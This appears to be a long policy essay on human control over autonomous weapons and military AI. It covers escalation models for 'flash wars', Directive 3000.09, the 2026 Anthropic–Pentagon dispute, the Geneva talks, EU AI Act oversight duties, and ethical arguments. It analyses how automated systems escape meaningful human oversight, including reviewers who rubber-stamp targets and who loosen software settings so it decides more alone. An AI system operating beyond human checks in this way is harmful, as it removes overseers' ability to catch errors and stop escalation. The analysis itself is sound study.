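Connecting systems can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose that one in ten vehicles flagged by a surveillance system is really a missile launcher. A sensor that checks them confirms 90 per cent of the launchers, but also wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the other vehicles. After one confirmation, the chance that a vehicle is a launcher is 50 per cent. A second independent confirmation raises it to 90 per cent, and a third to nearly 99 per cent. But if the second and third reports are copies of the first that have passed through other units' databases, the chance is still 50 per cent, even though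 the officer sees three confirmations.

Engineers can reduce this risk by labelling each report with the origin of every observation it uses, and having the software count origins instead of reports. This would keep a copied report from being counted twice, but it would not detect two sensors making the same mistake for the same reason, such as when their image-recognition programs were trained on the same mislabelled photographs.

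### When opposing systems react to each other

The errors described so far arise inside one side's network, but the enemy's network adds a further danger because each side's actions become the other side's sensor data. If each side's software answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it has just faced, the force grows about sixfold after ten responses. That takes 100 seconds if the responses are ten seconds apart and ten hours if they are an hour apart. If each side instead answers with 0.8 times the force, the fighting dies down at either speed.

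In this simple model, the response rule causes the growth, and speed determines only how long people have to change the rule. This is consistent with the simulated crises, in which the choice of language model and its situation mattered more than its pace. A cautious response rule is therefore valuable even when the systems are fast. But neither side can be sure of the other's rule, and each may misread what the other's machine has done.

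An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that errors by automated systems are dangerous partly because an adversary may take them for deliberate attacks. It cites the shooting down of Iran Air 655, which Iranian leaders treated as an act of aggression although the United States called it an accident. The article wrongly blames Aegis for the misidentification, but its point about Iran's reaction still holds. If an apology or explanation takes a day to arrive, a government can hold back until then, but software that responds within seconds would already have acted.

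### How connection can buy time

Connected sensors can also give people more time and better evidence. A radar aircraft gives a ship more time to respond to a low-flying missile, and independent sensors gave the nuclear warning officers of 1979 and 1980 better evidence. A working link to other radars might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

In each of these examples, the connection carried information to a person who could use it, and its arrival did not automatically fire a weapon. An extra link from a sensor to an officer loosens the coupling between warning and action, because the officer learns sooner and can compare more sources, while a link from a sensor directly to a weapon tightens that coupling. The same cable or radio network can carry either kind of link, depending on the rules people set for it.

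Crews have the extra time only while the network is working. When the links fail, crews who depend on shared data may be worse off than crews who never had it, especially if nobody tells them about the failure, as happened to the watch team on USS Gettysburg. Designers can help by showing clearly how old each piece of data is and by letting crews practise without the network.

### Is a flash war like a flash crash?

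A flash war is a hypothetical escalation between opposing automated systems that happens too quickly for people to intervene. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay by US Army officer Kyle Brown and two co-authors for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, draws an analogy with the 2010 stock market flash crash. A trader who sells during a fall may be acting sensibly while adding to a collapse that hurts everyone. Similarly, the essay argues, software designed to win a battle may escalate because that is its best immediate move, and so start a wider war. It also argues that if machines could behave so unexpectedly in a tightly regulated market, they could do worse in combat.

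The essay overstates its case in places. It gives the fall as more than 9 per cent in five minutes, but the market was already down more than 4 per cent before it suddenly dropped another 5 to 6 per cent. It also calls high-frequency trading the crash's primary driver, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues found that it only made an existing imbalance worse. These details don't affect the general comparison, which depends on how far battlefields resemble markets.

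In some ways, connecting fast systems is more dangerous on a battlefield than in a financial market. The Chicago exchange could pause futures trading for everyone because every order passed through its computers. The essay acknowledges that nobody has that kind of control over two opposing armed forces. Traders also had a common interest in an orderly market, while an army might welcome a pause that stopped only its enemy. No authority can reverse a missile strike the way the exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades after the close.

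However, missiles take time to arrive, whereas high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. A cruise missile flying at 250 m/s needs about 33 minutes to cover 500 km, so ten strikes, each launched in reply when the previous one landed, would take more than five hours even if software chose every response instantly. Ships 20 km apart could exchange ten missiles flying at 300 m/s in about 11 minutes. Cyberattacks, jamming and lasers involve almost no travel time. A flash war is therefore more plausible in cyberspace or at short range than in a missile exchange between distant countries.

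A missile's travel time is only a partial safeguard, however. It gives the country under attack time to think before responding, but the attacker usually cannot recall the missile. Software could also launch hundreds of missiles at once instead of waiting for each one to land. A short, fast clash may set off a slower, larger one. For example, an automated cyberattack might spread to nuclear warning computers, and the other side might mistake the damage for preparation for a first strike. Leaders would still have minutes or hours to decide, but their evidence would be misleading.

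#### Evidence from drone incidents

Nobody has yet documented a flash war, but several clashes involving drones show how people slow or speed escalation. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. According to The Forge, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate, and the United States launched cyberattacks instead. An automated response would have left no time to reconsider.

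In February 2018, Israel destroyed an armed Iranian drone that had entered from Syria. The incident could have ended there, but Israel then struck the airbase the drone had come from. Syria shot down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped after Russia intervened. People decided to escalate at each stage, so human control did not prevent the cycle, but the pace of human decisions left time for Russia to help end it.

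The Forge argues that drones encourage leaders to take risks they would not take with a crewed aircraft. It also cites research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, based on war games and surveys, which found that the loss of a drone provokes milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Both may be true, so drones could make clashes more frequent but each one less likely to escalate. Their overall effect would then depend on the size of each change.

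### Substitutes for a referee

Brown and his co-authors propose an international circuit breaker for combat. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation that might combine the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If this measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would suspend or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued. Brown and his co-authors would make the mechanism compulsory through treaties, and they cite the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent.

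The paper acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. An invader could seize territory just before the pause and use the pause to dig in. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for stocks of a banned chemical, but an army could replace the inspected version of its software within minutes, and in a major war governments would have strong reasons to do so.

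A country can more easily limit its own systems, because this needs no agreement with the enemy. Annett and Giordano propose checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, where the system cannot continue until a person approves. For example, a ship's software might be allowed to shoot down incoming missiles but not to attack the base that launched them, or it might have to stop after a set number of shots at crewed targets. Such pre-authorised limits work best when they restrict retaliation but not immediate self-defence, because a crew under a saturation attack has no time for a checkpoint.

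Rival governments can also agree on how to handle accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after messages between them had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other and required regular meetings to discuss incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could set out how an uncrewed ship should behave near a foreign warship, so that breaking those rules would be easier to recognise as a fault.

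A hotline is useless if nobody answers, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Even a prompt call takes minutes, which is too slow to interrupt a 100-second exchange between machines. A call could still prevent the next, larger step if each side's own limits had already halted its systems.

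The United States and China took a first step towards a channel of this kind in 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

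In the announcement, the two governments agreed to communicate, but they did not establish a tested military hotline. To help in a clash between automated weapons, the channel would have to cover military systems, connect officials who could order a halt, and be staffed at all hours. The governments would also need to decide which malfunctions to report, although each might hesitate to tell the other that its weapons had failed.

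## What laws and policies require of the human

International humanitarian law already applies to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Those duties don't settle whether a person must approve each attack. The Pentagon has a more specific policy for American weapons, a European Union law covers some infrastructure, and governments agreed in November 2026 to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons.

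### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates.

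The directive sets out how officials can approve an autonomous weapon system, and it does not require a human in the loop for every attack. Before development starts, officials check that the design allows human judgement in "planning and employment". A commander can therefore exercise that judgement by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but all tanks of a given model are not. A Ukrainian FPV drone that follows a truck its pilot has locked on to is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that searches a grid square for any truck is autonomous, even though a person chose the square and the type of vehicle.

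Some cases are harder to classify. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered. At 30 km/h, each tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

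#### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. They check, among other things, the testing, the legal review, the training and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the software, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

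The table applies these rules to systems like those in earlier sections, as if American forces had bought all of them.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | No | The pilot selects the target |
| Drone that searches for a type of vehicle | Yes | The software selects the target |
| Patriot or Phalanx in automatic mode, defending a base or ship | No | The directive exempts supervised defences |
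| Software that attacks a computer network | No | The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities |
| Maven | Probably not | It recommends targets but is not itself a weapon |

The exemption for defences covers operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships or vehicles from saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond. They may target only equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons still need testing, training and a legal review.

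The exemption makes sense for defences that have only seconds to act. But the Patriot battery that shot down an American F-18 in 2003 was such a system, so the directive requires less senior review for a class of weapon with a record of friendly fire. Testing and training matter more for these systems because no senior review will catch problems missed earlier.

#### Limits the machine must keep

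An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. This rule combines pre-authorised limits with an automatic stop. For example, a Hornet that strayed out of its assigned area would have to break off or ask an operator.

The operator's display must be easy to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status and show how to switch functions on and off. A display that met this standard could have shown USS Gettysburg's watch team that its identification equipment was failing, and could have shown the officer in the F-18 case which mode his batteries were in.

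### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI that people can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention a human in the loop or a minimum level of human judgement.

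A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would stop hosting American forces. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. The memorandum does not itself abolish any test or review, so Gallego was warning about what a revision might do. But his question about staff is fair, because the Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff before the Minab strike.

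#### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may write some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The draft also bans using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would go further than current policy statements.

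A drone that has lost its radio link would have trouble meeting the requirement for manual control, unless an automatic fail-safe would satisfy it. The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of such weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Another part of the draft would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding essential military skills, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The House committee's version is shorter and would mainly require the Pentagon to update its policy. Congress does not appear to have passed a final bill by late November 2026.

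### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit how a military uses its software. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. They objected that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that a company should not have a veto over operations.

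Anthropic and the Pentagon were further apart than the officials' assurance suggests. The directive allows autonomous weapons after senior review, so "any lawful use" can include them. Anthropic's terms were stricter than that policy. The directive also requires realistic testing, which an unreliable model should fail, but Anthropic was in effect unwilling to rely on the Pentagon to apply that test.

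The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned how the government had treated a supplier, not how much human control a weapon needs.

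For future contracts, the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The government has a strong argument against letting suppliers disable software, because a unit in combat can't depend on a supplier's continued consent. Its argument against limits that both sides agree on before signing is weaker, since the Pentagon can buy from another company.

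Contract limits are a fragile form of human control because another supplier may not ask for them. They also would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where Claude was part of the Maven system, because people had approved the target.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol. The 2021 review conference ended without a deal to regulate autonomous weapons, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported.

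The next conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". But ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to open formal negotiations.

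#### What treaty supporters want

Supporters of a treaty had asked for more. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They argued that armies would otherwise make these weapons routine in warfare before any law restrained them. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

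The coalition wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The phrase "meaningful human control" has been common in this debate since the British organisation Article 36 promoted it in 2013, but governments have not agreed on a definition. Most proposed definitions require that a person understands the weapon, can foresee roughly what it will attack, limits where and how long it operates, and can be held responsible for the result.

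"Meaningful" implies a minimum level of control, whereas "appropriate" could allow almost any level in the right circumstances. Neither word necessarily requires a human in the loop. A captain who switches on Phalanx for a few minutes in open water, against missiles only, could have meaningful control without approving any shots. It would be harder to say that of an operator who sends a drone 100 km away to search a road that civilians use.

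The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, takes a similar position. In August the ICRC (2026) urged governments to start negotiations on a new protocol at the conference. It wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that directly target people, and to restrict all others. After the conference the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It also pointed to an October UN committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations, according to Anews.

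#### Who opposed a binding mandate

ABC Color reports that Russia, the United States and Israel did most to block a binding mandate. The United States and Russia have argued for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In a 2016 statement, the United States added the practical objection that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. In his June memorandum, Trump also accused rivals of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A government that believes this may doubt that its rivals would obey a treaty.

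The American objection to a single standard is reasonable, because a rule that suits a planned strike would disable a ship's missile defence. But a treaty could set different rules for different weapons, as the ICRC and the campaigners propose, so the objection is not a good reason to reject all binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Her assessment is fair compared with 2021, and the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text. But any of the three opponents can block consensus when the two years end. Supporters could then adopt a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

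### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duty of human oversight for infrastructure. It applies to AI the law classes as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Suppliers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

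Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action, and it does not apply to much of the automation in a power grid. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it does not cover an ordinary protective relay. It could cover a controller that has learned from simulations which customers to disconnect, but a regulator would have to decide whether limits set beforehand count as effective oversight.

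The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as in a missile battery or a targeting system, but it covers a tool that both a grid company and an army use. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of infrastructure, so Article 14 does not cover most automated network defence. The American directive similarly excludes cyber weapons.

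None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The United States has no equivalent law for utilities. Department of Homeland Security policy requires human oversight of the department's own high-impact AI, including AI used in decisions that affect critical infrastructure. A recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, within the limits of the law, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

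### Time, information and the power to stop

A person can control a machine only with enough time, adequate information and a way to stop it. The instrument planned in Geneva has no final text to compare, but the other three address some of these conditions.

| | Time to decide | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No minimum | A clear display and feedback on the system's status | Operators can deactivate functions, and the weapon must stop or ask if it can't keep within its limits |
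| Senate draft | No minimum reported | Monitoring data, and records of how the system chose targets | Operators can intervene, with manual control as a fail-safe |
| Article 14 | No minimum | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Overseers can reject the output or halt the system |

The requirements are weakest on how much time a person must be given to make a judgment. The directive limits how long an attack may last but sets no minimum time for a person to judge it. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, which implies enough time, but it gives no way to calculate how much. The American nuclear guidance of 2007 provides a method, which is to compare the time available with the time a crew needs. The ICRC's 2021 treaty proposals call for "timely" human intervention, and the experts in Geneva could define "timely" using a similar comparison.

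The duties on information mostly concern the state of the machine rather than conditions outside it. A display can correctly show that every component works while the target file still lists a school as a naval base. None of the three texts requires the reviewer to see evidence from a separate source.

The power to stop the system gets the most attention, perhaps because designers can provide it with a button. But an officer who has 14 seconds to decide, or who is given a misleading file, may have no reason to press it.

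### How to check compliance

The Pentagon mostly checks its own compliance, and an outside review suggests that it does so unevenly. In that review, published on 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps staff apply those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, but Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to follow the strategy based on them.

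The Senate's draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office a larger role, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In Europe, suppliers of AI for infrastructure will generally assess their own compliance before selling a system. Users must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suppliers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

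Logs are the best place for an inspector to start. They can show how long each reviewer had a file open, whether the reviewer looked at a recent image and how often reviewers rejected a recommendation. Reviews that lasted 20 seconds would be easy to spot. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may be careless or the software may be right.

An inspector could tell the difference by secretly adding known errors to a training exercise, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss 5 per cent of such errors, their chance of catching 59 in a row is just under 5 per cent. Catching all 59 would be good evidence that a team's miss rate is below 5 per cent, if the planted errors resembled real ones and the team worked at its wartime pace. For faster systems, the inspector could run a timed trial with a real crew.

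Governments are unlikely to let a rival run such tests on their weapons. A treaty could instead require them to preserve records of each attack and investigate suspected violations. It would also have to require them to publish the results. The Pentagon has delayed publishing its results in the Minab case.

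## The arguments for and against keeping a human in the loop

The rules leave open how much a person must do, partly because people disagree about what the person is for. Supporters of human control argue that people catch errors, that somebody must be responsible, that killing requires human judgement, and that delay restrains escalation. Each reason implies a different job. A person meant to catch errors needs time and evidence just before the action, whereas a person meant to take responsibility could do so weeks earlier.

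### Catching the machine's errors

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 CNAS report by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, examines the danger of malfunctions. According to Gizmodo's summary, a person who controls a semi-autonomous weapon can switch it off when it begins to fail, but an autonomous weapon can do damage before anyone intervenes. If a software fault made a gun fire at the wrong targets every ten seconds, and its supervisor needed two minutes to notice and stop it, the gun would fire 12 times. Fifty guns with the same fault would fire 600 times. If a person had to approve each shot, the fault would do harm only when that person failed to notice it.

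People may also notice things that software cannot detect. ARI gives the example of an image-recognition model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would perform poorly over Germany or Russia because the landscapes differ. The model would give no warning that its answers had become unreliable.

How much a reviewer helps depends on what share of a machine's errors they catch and what share of its correct recommendations they reject. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Both reviewers below reject 3 per cent of the correct ones.

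| | Reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors | Reviewer who catches 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 5 |
| Errors left | 20, or 2% of the total | 45, or 4.5% of the total |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 28.5, or 2.85% of the total | 28.5, or 2.85% of the total |

The weaker reviewer rejects almost six correct recommendations for every error they catch. This ratio gets worse as the machine improves. If only 0.5 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, even the stronger reviewer would reject about 30 correct recommendations while catching 3 errors.

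Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm follows when a reviewer wrongly rejects a recommendation. Staff can reconsider a strike on a building and carry it out the next day, but they may have no second chance to stop an incoming missile. In the earlier Patriot example, each missed missile killed 1,000 people and each mistaken shot killed 10. With those figures, the stronger reviewer would save 300 lives by stopping 30 mistaken shots and lose 28,500 by blocking 28.5 necessary ones.

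How often human reviewers catch errors depends on whether they have independent evidence and enough time. The reviewers of the school in Minab apparently lacked independent evidence, and a crew with 14 seconds has too little time.

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that reviewers would get either in a major war. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they compare the reviewer to a television character who has to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt and hides them in her hat when she falls behind. They predict that officers who can't keep up will approve recommendations in bundles, accept them unread, or change the software's settings without permission so that it shows them less or decides more by itself. The record would still show human control. Their main evidence from a real war is the testimony about Lavender, so the forecast is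 plausible but not based on measurement. It also assumes that recommendations would keep coming at the same rate for each reviewer, although an army can usually hire more reviewers or produce fewer recommendations.

CNA, an American organisation that analyses military operations, found from recent battlefield experience that human control limited to the final decision to fire would not adequately protect civilians (CNA, 2018). This is a reason to keep the final check and also to check targets earlier, when analysts can still correct the record.

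### Someone must be responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine commits a war crime. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons for the attack.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible, and rejects all three. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and they could not predict the choices of a system that learns from experience. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control its choice of target, so punishment would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. If it could suffer in a way that mattered morally, it would deserve the same concern as a soldier, and sending it to war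 in a soldier's place would gain nothing. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to bear the blame. He holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

His critics use the comparison with children against him. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that nobody hesitates to blame Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, for killings by the children he armed. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, and they argue that the same applies to giving one to a machine.

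They accept that some deaths may still be nobody's fault. A bridge has a tolerance level, meaning the conditions it must withstand. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, there may be no one to blame. Regulators would have to set a similar level for autonomous weapons and test whether they meet it. A single mistake could not show that a weapon falls short, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show that a malaria drug is unsafe. An army would need about 3,000 attacks in a row without a mistake to have good evidence of an error rate below one in 1,000, and a major software update could make those results irrelevant.

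Military practice also supports the critics. Filler notes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep at the time. Filler argues that if nobody answers for what an AI system does, the institution has either chosen that outcome or allowed it through neglect.

This reply is convincing for current weapons. Sparrow himself likens them to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk of a stray shell. For now, his argument requires a named person to answer for the weapon's use, but not someone to approve each shot.

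Human approval would not fully solve Sparrow's problem of assigning responsibility. He describes a fighter pilot who decides to fire because software has marked an aircraft as hostile, and asks who is responsible for the decision behind the mark. An officer who approves a target that Maven has ranked is in much the same position. People approved the school in Minab as a target, and the Pentagon has still not made public who was at fault.

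### Killing requires human judgement

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody may delegate the decision to kill to an automated process, and that a person must make an informed and considered decision about every use of lethal force. He would therefore object to an autonomous weapon even if it made few mistakes and a general took responsibility for them.

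His case is partly legal. Civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, but deciding whether someone is doing so takes interpretation. Under Red Cross guidelines, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. A man carrying a shovel beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Human Rights Watch similarly argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions, which it thought a robot could not do.

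Software may get better at such distinctions, so Asaro separates whether a machine could decide well from whether it should decide at all. He compares killing in war to a trial. A program might match the accuracy of human judges, but a defendant has a right to a hearing in which people consider the evidence and question whether the rule fits the case. Asaro thinks a person facing lethal force is owed human consideration too. He adds that the person deciding must also have time, training, information and accountability, and that someone who must rapidly confirm a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton". By that standard, the 20-second reviews of targets in Gaza that an officer described fail as clearly as an autonomous weapon would.

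Sparrow later gave a related reason in *Robots and Respect* (2016), that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a published response with the same title, answers that widely accepted weapons also fail to show this respect. An artillery crew, for example, rarely sees the people its shells kill and does not consider them individually.

A commander may prefer a human process because it is more predictable than a tightly limited but less proven AI system. Filler argues that if the AI system is more precise, that commander is accepting avoidable harm to keep a clear conscience.

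The artillery comparison weakens Asaro's demand for a separate decision about each life, since few armies meet that demand now. However, someone chooses where the shells will land and can find out who is there. A drone that searches a road for trucks takes away part of that choice. Filler's objection depends on evidence that such systems spare civilians. If that evidence appeared, Asaro would still oppose them, and the remaining disagreement would be a moral one that error rates could not resolve. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) is closer to Asaro's position, arguing that states must keep human control over the use of force for ethical as well as legal reasons.

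### Delay and escalation

Scharre's other argument is about war between states. He told 80,000 Hours that militaries have to go faster to keep up with each other, and that the result could be a flash war. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that protect stock markets. He also thinks nobody has a good answer to how governments would stop a war fought at superhuman speed. A person who must approve each escalation can partly substitute for the missing circuit breaker.

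An essay on flash wars from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a human in the loop may only delay escalation unless something can halt the machines on every side. It also argues that human intervention could make matters worse by adding uncertainty.

Delay is useful mainly because it gives people a chance to act. In 2019 President Trump used the time before a planned strike on Iran to cancel it. One side can also gain some of this time without the other's cooperation. In the earlier example, two forces that answered each other every ten seconds made ten responses in 100 seconds. If one of them took an hour before each of its five responses, the exchange would last just over five hours. But the faster side may act again before the slower side responds. A country can therefore safely delay its retaliation only if its defences keep working in the meantime, and those defences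 may have to be automatic.

### Would machines obey the law better?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He proposes an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned action against the laws of war and the commander's orders and block anything prohibited. As Asaro summarises the argument, a robot could also avoid some human failings because it could sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to. It could wait to see whether a car that did not stop at a checkpoint was dangerous, when a frightened soldier might shoot. As Simpson and Müller describe Arkin's test, deploying the robots is justified if fewer people die than when humans fight.

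The shooting down of Iran Air 655 gives this idea some support, because the ship's sensors showed the airliner climbing while the ship's crew, under stress, reported that it was descending. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 count against it, because the software misclassified the aircraft.

Asaro doubts that anyone can turn the laws of war into program rules, since applying them takes more interpretation than applying the rules of chess. Filler objects that Arkin's side "mistakes consistency for morality", because a machine that does not seek revenge cannot recognise a reason for mercy either. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that accounts of more humane machines are often too abstract and idealised.

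Arkin's strongest point is that an autonomous robot can wait before firing because it does not have to protect itself, but the operator of a remotely controlled robot can also wait, because he or she is not in danger. Arkin's claim that autonomous robots would do better than that operator remains a hypothesis until someone publishes a comparison of the two. Armies could make one by giving both the same realistic scenarios and counting unlawful attacks.

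### Blame without power

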